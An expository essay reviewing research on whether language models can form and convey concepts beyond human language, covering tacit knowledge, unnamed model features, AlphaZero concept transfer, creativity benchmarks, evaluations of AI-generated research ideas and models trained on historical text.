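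A medical student can read about a disease in a textbook but has to see patients to learn what the symptoms look like. The teacher points to cases, and the student has to work out what they have in common. In Polanyi's view, a student who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher could not put into words.

Polanyi thought that scientific discovery had the same structure. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, he cites William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science, on how isolated observations merge into parts of a whole. If a scientist can see a pattern before being able to describe it, a breakthrough may begin with a concept that has not yet been put into words.

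The physicist Michael Faraday knew little mathematics. He pictured lines of force filling the space around a magnet, like the curves that iron filings form on a sheet of paper. James Clerk Maxwell later turned this picture into equations, and students now learn about fields from textbooks. Faraday's case is good evidence that images help people reach new concepts, but not that the finished concepts are beyond words. Polanyi himself accepted that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, so a person's tacit knowledge may later be put into words. Many language models now learn from images too, which gives them some access to what Faraday saw, but none to what a cyclist feels while riding.

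### Knowledge that has not reached the text yet

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) applies the idea of tacit knowledge to language models. One of its examples is an early type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the connecting wire short. A longer wire has more inductance, which slows a sudden pulse of current. Many who copied the arrangement did not know why it worked, and the explanation appeared in print only later.

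Collins and Thorne argue that new science usually goes through a stage in which experts talk before anyone writes much down. Talk also teaches scientists what to ignore. In a 2014 study, Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that criticised the usual design of their detectors. They agreed that it looked professional but recognised it as fringe work and did not follow it up, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal. A model that learns from published writing misses most of the conversations through which physicists learn to make such judgements.

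The instruction that laser builders needed, to keep the wire short, is easy to put into words. Nobody had written it down because nobody had realised the wire's length mattered. An agent with laboratory equipment could find this out by varying the set-up, and one with a microphone could learn it from the successful group. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might one day sit in on experts' conversations, though they think it would also need something like a physicist's general apprenticeship. Their argument is therefore strongest for a model that has only published text. It matters less in mathematics, where people have to write a proof down before others will accept it.

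They also argue that language models seem to become cleverer because people have written down more solutions or corrected the models by hand. This cannot explain how models solved open problems in 2026, because nobody had written down the solutions.

### What brain research implies for language models

Riley's case against language models relies on neuroscience. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews the evidence on whether people need language to think. Some people with severe aphasia, who can no longer use words or grammar properly because of brain damage, can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes. In scans of healthy people, the brain areas that respond to sentences are largely inactive when people do mathematics, reason logically or read computer code.

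Some deaf children spend years with little or no language because their parents cannot sign. They can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. Conversely, people with certain genetic disorders have intellectual disabilities but nearly typical language. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any form of thought that researchers have tested, though they allow that someone may yet find an exception.

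According to Landymore, Riley infers from research on the human brain that language models imitate the communicative function of language and not the separate process of thinking. The blogger rollofthedice2 disputes this inference in *The Larger Language Mistake*, and it is weak because the research is about how the human brain divides up its work. A language model has no separate region for thinking, so any reasoning it does takes place in the same network that produces its words. Text also records the results of people's thinking, and a network needs more than grammar to predict the last line of a calculation. If people can think without words, that is a reason to expect that a network's internal representations could carry a thought it has no word for.

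The evidence from aphasia also leaves open how many of our concepts we could have acquired without language. An adult who can still do algebra after losing language probably learned algebra through language. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves call language a powerful tool for passing on cultural knowledge.

Some philosophers and linguists give language a larger role in thought. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts as well as expressing them. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, uses evidence from AI to argue that only AI systems with extensive training in language can reason across a wide range of subjects. He explains that a text keeps the facts people care about and drops the rest, which makes prediction manageable. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5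 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3.

Rothschild's explanation also suggests that a model trained on text would be at a disadvantage when a new concept depends on details that writers left out because they thought them unimportant. The length of the laser's wire and the water supply in Farr's cholera records are examples. A model can combine the facts in a text in many new ways and still be unable to recover one that every writer omitted.

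### Concepts inside a model that match no word

A network can form a concept that its training data never mentions. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned to add on a clock face with 113 positions, where 100 + 20 comes to 7. Its training data consisted only of sums in symbols. The network had nevertheless learned to treat each number as an angle around a circle, and it combined the angles using the identity

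cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b.

Mathematicians have known this identity for centuries, so it was not a new discovery. But no one had given the network angles or programmed it to use them.

Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero never saw a human game, but many of its internal representations corresponded closely to concepts human players use, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*.

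Researchers who study larger language models often use software that breaks each internal state down into a few recurring patterns, called features. Some features respond to a coherent group of passages but match no single word. So a model can represent a concept that has no name in its training text. This alone is a modest result, because most unnamed concepts are ones that people don't need to name, such as an apology in a legal letter.

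In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines have different concepts and will need new words to communicate about them. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to make such words. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The researchers added a made-up word to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding. In each of the 2,100 training examples, the prompt asked a question and used the made-up word to request a kind of answer, and the reply had some property, such as being one sentence long.

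They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the examples the new word closed:

(score with the new word − normal score) ÷ (score in the examples − normal score).

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, shortening answers to about two sentences.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what the new word meant, though they had never trained it on a definition. Gemma's description of a word that produced wrong answers included the phrase "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To test whether such descriptions were accurate, they had a stronger model summarise Gemma's replies to twelve questions as an instruction, then used that instruction in place of the new word. They also tried the synonyms that Gemma suggested.

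| Property of the answers | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Very long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A full description usually worked nearly as well as the trained word, while a single existing word did much worse. The clearest exception was the word for answers full of "like", where the description closed only 32% of the gap even though a person could explain the property in one sentence. A model's failure to describe a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept can't be put into words.

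One of the synonyms Gemma suggested, "lack" for one-sentence answers, made little sense to people. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same request, the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model that had no part in the training. Both models associated "lack" with shorter answers, an association that human readers do not have.

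People chose and could name all seven properties, so these results do not show that Gemma had a concept beyond human language. Another experiment came closer by training a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable than a reference answer. People can define this property but would struggle to recognise it by reading. The property was present in 28% of Gemma's answers when its prompt included five examples, and in 67% with a trained word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's summary of the work, says that nobody yet knows under what conditions a model can describe what it has learned.

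### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A concept that a machine has and people lack would be more useful if people could learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for such concepts in chess. They represented each concept as a list of numbers that scores any internal state of the network, and looked for simple lists that scored positions along a plan AlphaZero chose higher than positions along a plan it rejected.

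Most of what this search finds could be familiar to chess players, so Schut and colleagues filtered the results. They kept a concept only if another AI system that lacked it could learn it from examples and use it to choose better moves. To test for novelty, they tried to reconstruct each concept from the patterns AlphaZero's network produces on human games and from those it produces on AlphaZero's own games. They rejected any concept that they could not reconstruct better from the patterns for AlphaZero's games.

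Four grandmasters took part in the study, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

These percentages are based on few puzzles. The first three players each had 12 per round and the fourth had 16. Together they solved 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it, and the fourth player solved just one more than before. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty. It also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The results are encouraging, but they give only a rough idea of how much the players learned.

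Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to players only by example, without putting them into words, and a grandmaster could then describe part of one unnamed concept learned from the network. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square from which it would soon have to retreat, while the grandmaster had moved it directly to its final square. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster could explain that the detour provoked a pawn advance that left a weakness. In one continuation, that weakness made it worth giving up the queen for two lesser pieces, which goes against one of the first principles that chess players learn.

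Provoking a pawn advance is an old idea in chess, and Schut and colleagues say that many of the concepts combined known ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. They still count such combinations as knowledge that only the machine had. In the published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues stress that they extracted this knowledge without knowing beforehand what it was. They could trust it because AlphaZero plays better chess than any person. A researcher who found an unnamed pattern in a language model's representation of cell biology, for example, would have no such guarantee that it was worth learning.

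### Reasoning in internal states

In short reasoning, a model is not limited to what it can write. When Claude named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it used an internal representation of Texas that it did not have to write down. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

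A model's internal states can also carry far more information than the text they produce. A choice among 50,000 word pieces conveys at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. If the internal state behind that choice consisted of 4,000 numbers, it would hold 4,000 bits even if each number held only one, more than 250 times as much as the choice conveys.

Longer reasoning does depend on writing, because a network has a fixed number of layers and can carry out only so many steps in a row before it has to produce the next piece of text. When it works on later pieces, it can use the internal states behind earlier ones, but a result that first appears in layer 30 is available only to the layers above it. To use that result in a calculation that starts from the first layer, the model has to write it down.

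This restriction comes from the models' design, and researchers have tried removing it. In 2024 a team at Meta trained a small model to feed its last internal state back in as the next input without turning it into a word, a method they called Coconut. It helped with logic puzzles that required searching through several possible routes, apparently because one state could represent more than one route at once. It did worse than ordinary written reasoning on school mathematics problems.

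Writing helps discovery by making ideas easier to check. Another agent can criticise a written argument, a computer can run code, and Lean can check a proof. A concept that stays inside the network may guide a model to a good answer, but nobody can easily test whether the concept itself is sound.

### What an agent's notes preserve

Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. If an agent forms a useful concept during a session, the internal states that represent it normally disappear when the session ends. Software can save those states, but a different model could not read them. In practice, the agent's next session starts with whatever the agent wrote in its files, and other agents learn of the concept by reading the same files.

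Notes can lose a great deal. Suppose an agent develops a definition over 200,000 tokens of work and then summarizes it in 500. The note may state the definition correctly but omit the versions that failed, the borderline cases and the signs that the definition will help with a problem. An agent that later reads the note is in much the same position as Polanyi's medical student with only a textbook.

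Using a familiar word for the new concept may make this worse. *KoAGE* asked models how new Korean words had been formed. If a word looked familiar, the models tended to keep their earlier analysis even after reading the correct definition. If an agent gives an old word a new meaning in its notes, later sessions might drift back to the old meaning.

Less is lost in mathematics and code, because an agent can state a concept exactly. Defining negative numbers as pairs of counting numbers takes a few lines, and those lines give a reader the whole definition. If the definition is written in Lean, a computer can also check every later use of it. A note in code can include a program that tests whether something is an example of the concept, as AM's definitions did. This is one reason the limits of language matter less in mathematics than in laboratory science.

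An exact record of a concept can fail to convey what the concept is for. The definition of a group is short, but it doesn't show that groups explain which equations can be solved using roots. A proof can be equally unhelpful, as mathematicians found with the 17-million-line proof on the Riemann hypothesis.

Agents can make up for some of this by saving examples as well as definitions. Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of each property into a prompt, without any training. Gemma-3-4B performed far worse than it had with a trained word, but the much stronger Gemini-2.5-Pro did quite well. Better models may therefore close more of the gap Polanyi described between seeing examples and grasping what they have in common. An agent could leave its successors a set of solved problems, much as Schut and colleagues did for the grandmasters.

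Continued training on an agent's notes and solved problems would do more, because the concept would become part of the model's weights. The model could then use the concept without looking it up, and every copy of the model would acquire it at once, which no human teacher can achieve. The writer Gwern Branwen has proposed a loop that would run in the background and train a model on connections it finds for itself.

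The main difficulty is adding a concept without damaging what the model already knows. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) presents a method for teaching a trained model new words, such as "COVID-19", that appeared after its training. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the word y after the text x, the method aims to leave these probabilities unchanged whenever x contains none of the new words:

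p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x).

This protects the model's earlier knowledge, but it also means the model should never bring up a new word unless someone else has used it first. That rule is sensible for the name of a disease but would be bad for a scientific breakthrough. Natural selection became important because biologists thought of it when they looked at beaks and camouflage that nobody had yet explained in those terms. To use a new concept this way, a model has to respond differently to old text, so developers cannot protect all of its previous behaviour. They would also need to be fairly sure the concept was good, since a mistake is much easier to delete from a file of notes than from a model's weights.

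## Experiments on the research ideas that models generate

Before developers train a model on concepts it has generated, they need a way to tell whether those concepts are any good. In most experiments on this question, researchers ask models to combine ideas, and people or software judge the results. Models usually get high marks for originality, but the marks tend to fall when someone carries out the ideas or searches the literature for them.

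### Joining unrelated things

KOMBINE, from a rewritten version of *Combinatorial Creativity* (2025) by Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, tests how models combine ideas. A model receives two things with no established connection, drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and has to join them in one of three ways. Suppose they are a volcano and a library. An association connects them through a chain of facts, such as Vesuvius burying the town of Herculaneum and preserving a library of scrolls there. An analogy describes one thing using the other's structure. A library, like a volcano, grows from the layers that each period leaves behind. For a blend, the model has to find a general pattern that fits both and build something new from it. If the pattern is a store that fills up out of sight, the result might be an archive that keeps its documents sealed until enough people ask for them,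 then releases them all at once.

Software scores surprise and originality by turning the words of an answer into lists of numbers and measuring how far apart the lists are. Language models score usefulness and judge whether a combination has features that its parts lack, as "pet fish" does.

Schapiro and colleagues tested 35 models and 75 adults recruited online. The adults scored below nearly every model on all three tasks. Models did 10 to 16 percentage points worse on blends than on the other two tasks, mainly because they had trouble finding the general pattern. This weakness matters for science because new concepts often depend on such a pattern. Darwin, for example, needed a sense of "selection" that covered both a breeder choosing which pigeons to mate and a hard winter affecting which animals survive.

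When models had to invent a concept, they often gave it properties that other models had also invented, especially models from the same company. People's answers included more everyday objects and more words for movement, while models named more scientists and cities and more often mentioned who had written or studied something.

The comparison with people is weak because the adults were not scientists and had no particular reason to care about the task. KOMBINE's task is also easier than discovery because it supplies the pair of concepts. A field with 10,000 concepts has about 50 million pairs, and part of Darwin's achievement was noticing that Malthus's work was relevant to the origin of species. A random pair also isn't tied to a problem, so a judge can call a blend useful even if nobody needs it.

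### A trade-off between novelty and usefulness

The first version of *Combinatorial Creativity* described a different experiment, on networks small enough to train from scratch. Schapiro and colleagues built an artificial world of concepts joined by labelled links. They trained models on the individual links, then asked for a path from one concept to another that used certain labels and avoided others. They defined a path's novelty as

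novelty = a × (number of steps) + b × (average surprise of the labels),

where a and b are adjustable weights and the surprise of a label with probability w is −log w. With both weights set to 1 and natural logarithms, a single step whose label has a probability of 0.25 scores 1 + 1.39 = 2.39. Two steps whose labels have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.01 score 2 + 3.00 = 5.00. A path that broke any of the conditions had a usefulness of zero, and otherwise its usefulness rose with the number of conditions. Its creativity was novelty multiplied by usefulness.

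The models had about 1 million, 10 million or 100 million adjustable weights. Larger models did better overall, and each size had a best number of layers, which was about eight for the largest models. But at every size, the paths became less novel as the number of conditions rose. Schapiro and colleagues took this to suggest that the trade-off may be built into today's language models, which would cast doubt on their long-term creative potential.

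The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Each extra condition rules out some paths, so even a perfect searcher might have to settle for a less novel path and could never find a more novel one. Some of the decline may therefore come from the task and not from the models. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones and had to recall every link from memory, whereas an agent can look up facts and check its answer.

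### Whether creativity tests predict anything else

Psychologists often measure creativity with short word tests, and researchers now give the same tests to language models. In the Divergent Association Task, a person or model names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, such as "ocean", "mathematics" and "hammer". Software turns each word into a list of numbers and calculates

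score = 100 × the average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of words,

where similarity is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. A simple program that chooses words by these distances scored 94.1, well above the averages for people (78.4) and language models (81.1). So a high score does not require anything that most people would call creativity.

In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave four word tests to 55 models and compared the scores with the models' results in creative writing, variety of answers, KOMBINE and a test of scientific ideas. They also subtracted from each result the value predicted by the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, because generally capable models tend to do well at everything.

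In the word test that best predicted KOMBINE scores, models produce chains of free associations. Its correlation with KOMBINE was 0.70, where 1 would be perfect, but this fell to 0.22 after the correction and was no longer statistically significant. Its correlation with the quality of scientific ideas was 0.44, and this also lost significance after the correction. Only about 20 models had enough data for the corrected comparison on science, so it could have missed a modest link. No test predicted every outcome, though the Divergent Association Task still predicted creative writing after the correction.

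None of the tests predicted how varied a model's answers were. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the Divergent Association Task, but it used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40. Training a model to follow instructions can make it better at giving one unusual answer while shrinking its range of answers. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after this training. It raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words that a model used over 40 attempts from 296 to 97.

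### Borrowing from a distant field

In 1941 the Swiss engineer George de Mestral got the idea for Velcro from the tiny hooks on burrs stuck in his dog's fur. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models can come up with such ideas when asked. The study asked 140 adults and seven models for new features for ten everyday products, such as a backpack or a car. Some had to borrow from a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus or a hospital, and others started from a need that existing products did not meet. About 900 other adults then rated the ideas from 1 to 5.

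Borrowing raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. The models' ideas were more original on average than people's under either instruction, and OpenAI's o3 averaged 3.83 with borrowing. But telling the models to borrow made no significant difference to them as a group. It helped the two best models only when the source was remote from the product, adding 0.24 points for the most distant tenth of pairs. One possible reason is that models draw on many fields without being told to, though Liu and colleagues could not test this.

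The study's first author also scored all 1,400 borrowed ideas by hand and found that most people had carried over how the source looks, while most models had carried over how it works. Given a pickle as the source for a car, many people suggested bumpy green paint, while a model suggested tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches. Given a cactus as the source for a backpack, people suggested thorns to deter thieves, and models suggested spines that collect drinking water from the air. The raters tended to find people's ideas more useful when those ideas carried over more of how the source works.

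This counts in the models' favour, since Darwin's analogy with breeding also depended on how breeding works. But only one person did the scoring, and the human participants may have made less effort. In addition, o3, one of the models under test, rewrote every idea in a common style before the ratings, but a pilot study without the rewriting ranked the models in the same order.

Originality ratings may have little to do with scientific value. The more original raters found an idea, the less feasible they generally thought it was, with a correlation of −0.74. One of the human ideas rated most original was a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. Raters also judged more distant combinations to be more original, whereas Li and colleagues found that papers drawing on more distant fields tend to be less disruptive.

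### Ratings before and after the research

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison of research proposals by language models and experts. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each wrote one proposal for a new way of prompting language models, on a topic such as reducing bias or factual errors.

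A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. For each topic, it searched for related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who or what had written them.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the system's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. The difference is a little under half a standard deviation, so the two sets of scores overlap substantially. The overall scores, 4.85 for the system and 4.68 for the experts, did not differ significantly. When one of the study's researchers chose among the system's ideas by hand, the selected ideas averaged slightly higher for novelty, at 5.81.

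The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them into two random halves and tested how well one half's scores separated the other half's top quarter of ideas from its bottom quarter. The accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

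Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested how the ideas worked in practice. They recruited 43 researchers to each carry out a random proposal from a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen of the proposals came from experts and 24 from the AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results as short papers, which new reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas had come from.

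| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores, but with only 43 projects this final difference could be due to chance. These 24 AI ideas had begun with an expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for the AI ideas in the first study, so some of them had probably received generous reviews by chance. That may explain a little of the drop, but their effectiveness score fell by 1.88, which is much more than generous reviews would explain.

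Most of the drop seems to have happened because reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work. Once they had the results, they noticed small improvements, missing comparisons and high costs. In six of the AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money, but excluding these projects did not change the conclusions.

Scores given before the research generally predicted later scores poorly, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to seem less exciting afterwards. This is a serious problem for any system that generates many ideas and keeps those that look best. Novelty scores fell by about a point, even though the researchers were not allowed to change the core of a method. Reviewers' novelty scores therefore seem to partly reflect how promising an idea looks to them.

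Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so we can learn little from these scores about how good current models' ideas are. The studies were also unlikely to detect a new concept from a person or a model. Si and colleagues asked for prompting methods that one researcher could try within three months, and reviewers spent about half an hour on each proposal. A review of a single project also cannot show whether other people will reuse a concept.

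### Proposals that resemble existing papers

Reviewers may also call an idea novel because they have not read the paper that already contains it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, therefore asked 13 experts to assume that each document they read was plagiarised and to look for its sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals generated with Si and colleagues' software, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an agent that runs whole research projects.

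The experts scored each document from 1 for completely original to 5 for a direct copy. When an expert gave a 4 or a 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. These authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The total was 18, or 36%, including cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. The confirmed cases included two of the four examples that Si and colleagues had published. The experts considered only two documents completely original. The software's automatic plagiarism check removed only about 1% of proposals.

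Seven of the 12 confirmed cases scored 5, meaning that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, so those ideas were not new. The other five scored 4, meaning that a large part of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Academics rightly object to the missing credit, but the combination might still have been new.

Gupta and Pruthi's results are good evidence that ordinary reviews overstate the novelty of AI proposals. But they cannot show that models copy more often than researchers do, because the study included no human-written proposals, and experts who expect plagiarism are likely to find more of it.

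### Models propose bridges more often than people do

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the kinds of ideas that people and models have. They used a language model to extract the main idea from each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, and to identify four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to it. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked them to propose research ideas. Another model sorted all the ideas by the kind of gap they addressed, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation or two literatures that nobody had connected.

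About 12% of the human ideas were mainly motivated by connecting separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the ideas from the nine models, depending on the model. About 5% of the human ideas mainly used synthesis as their method, compared with 23% to 39% of the models' ideas. Even for the closest model, more than a third of the ideas would have had to change category to match the human pattern of motivations. The human papers more often set out to explain something, measure it, or find out where a method fails.

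This is the most direct evidence so far that language models rely on recombination more than researchers do, but the design exaggerates the difference. The prompt asked models to find gaps across the papers they had been given, which encouraged them to propose bridges between those papers. The researchers could also draw on their own failed experiments and conversations, while the models had only a few abstracts. The categories also partly reflect how someone presents an idea. Darwin could have described natural selection as a bridge between breeding and economics, or as an explanation of why species are so well suited to their surroundings.

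Still, most of the connections that the stronger models made between concepts were not crude. The model that sorted the ideas labeled only 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as superficial combinations, compared with about 21% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

Shahhosseini and colleagues cite evidence that giving a model more relevant papers often makes its output less varied, because the output stays too close to those papers. They also describe a system that arranges existing ideas in a network and follows the links between them. It scored 3.83 for novelty, compared with 2.44 for a model with an ordinary prompt.

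Variety matters more than average quality for breakthroughs. Suppose, for illustration, that one distinct idea in a thousand contained a concept that could change a field. A study of 49 ideas would have about a 5% chance of including one, and the average score would hardly change if it did. A set of 4,000 distinct ideas would have a 98% chance, but Si and colleagues' system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and only about 200 were distinct, which would reduce the chance to 18%. Someone would then have to recognise the right idea, and the best AI judge that Si and colleagues tested agreed with human reviewers only 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

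### A hypothesis that the researchers already had

Even when a model's idea is right, it can be hard to tell how much of it came from the model. In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticise one another's proposals and rank the results. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues tested it on a question they had already answered in unpublished work.

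The question was about pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like particles. These pieces of DNA make the particle's head themselves but have to take the tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. A phage's tail usually attaches only to certain bacteria, so it was puzzling that the same pieces of DNA turned up in quite different species. Penadés and his colleagues had found that the heads can join with tails from various phages, including phages that infect other species. After two days, the co-scientist ranked essentially the same explanation first. According to Penadés, it also offered four other plausible hypotheses, one of which the team had never considered and went on to investigate.

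Press reports emphasised that the team had worked on the problem for years. Critics pointed out that the co-scientist had been given the team's 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA spread by taking tails from phages. The remaining step was to suggest that they could take tails from a wider range of phages. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

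Both sides can be right about this. The full explanation was not in print, so the co-scientist could not have copied it, and the team's experiments supported it. But people supplied the question and the most important clue, and they already knew the answer when they wrote the question, which makes it hard to avoid hinting at what matters. The hypothesis was a useful new link between known ideas. It needed no new concept, because biologists already had the ideas of a phage tail and of the range of species a phage can infect.

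Even if the prompt had left out the 2023 paper, it would still be unclear how much the system contributed, because the underlying model might have been trained on the paper.

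## Tests of whether a model can form a concept it was never taught

The surest way to rule out recall is to train a model only on texts from before anyone had the concept. An ordinary language model told to reason like a physicist in 1910 still has general relativity in its weights.

Deleting a single concept from modern training data is difficult. In an online discussion, one participant suggested removing every mention of angular momentum, the quantity that explains why skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms, and then testing whether a model could reinvent it. The participant later doubted the idea because it was unclear what else to delete. Physicists studied angular momentum long before they had the cross product, but they now use that operation to define it. Leaving the cross product in the training data would give the model a large hint, but removing it would damage much of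 what the model learns about other physics.

### Models trained on old texts

The best-known test comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he suggested training an AI system on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought current systems would clearly fail. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he put the cutoff at 1911, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's.

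Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so the training data for a model with either cutoff could include it. Zahavy thinks language models cannot make this conceptual step but might manage the mathematics, which was most of the work that remained. A cutoff of 1906 would therefore be a better test of his claim.

Several groups have trained models on historical text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens (pieces of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of it came from books in Harvard's library. The largest such model in the paper's comparison is Talkie-1930, from *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). It was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases up to the end of 1930. A team of economic historians has trained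 the Ranke-4B family of models on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

Luo and colleagues asked four of the historical models about events from before and after their cutoffs. They also gave the models a multiple-choice test of school science, on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Adjustable weights | Cutoff | Knew earlier events | Knew later events | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
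| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |

### How later knowledge gets in

Information about later events in a model's output is a sign that text from after the cutoff leaked into the training data. Levine and colleagues used software to remove documents containing phrases from after 1930. An earlier version of Talkie still produced information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-weight version produces information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

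Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running publications. The catalogue had dated these volumes by the year the series began. The same error could affect physics journals. The *Philosophical Magazine* began in 1798, so a 1920 volume that discussed relativity could be dated 1798 and pass the filter.

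The low percentages in the table probably understate the leakage. Under a stricter test that also required the right year, TypewriterLM passed on only one of 1,168 later events. But it also passed on just 6.2% of the earlier events, most of which were presumably in its training text. If its pass rate is the same for leaked events, about 16 of the later events (1 ÷ 0.062) were in its training text.

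Both teams also measured how surprising a model finds a description of an event. If the model gives the description a probability of p, its surprise is

−log₂ p ÷ (length in bytes),

where a byte is roughly one letter. A description of 100 bytes with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ scores 1.2. Surprise rises around each historical model's cutoff, while it stays roughly flat for a modern model. This shows that the cutoffs work on the whole, but an average over many events can hide a few leaked facts, and a few sentences about relativity could spoil the test.

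Later training can also introduce modern knowledge into a model trained on historical text. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge Talkie's replies as they taught it to hold a conversation, and they acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to the period. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by accepting only answers whose words came from a historical passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

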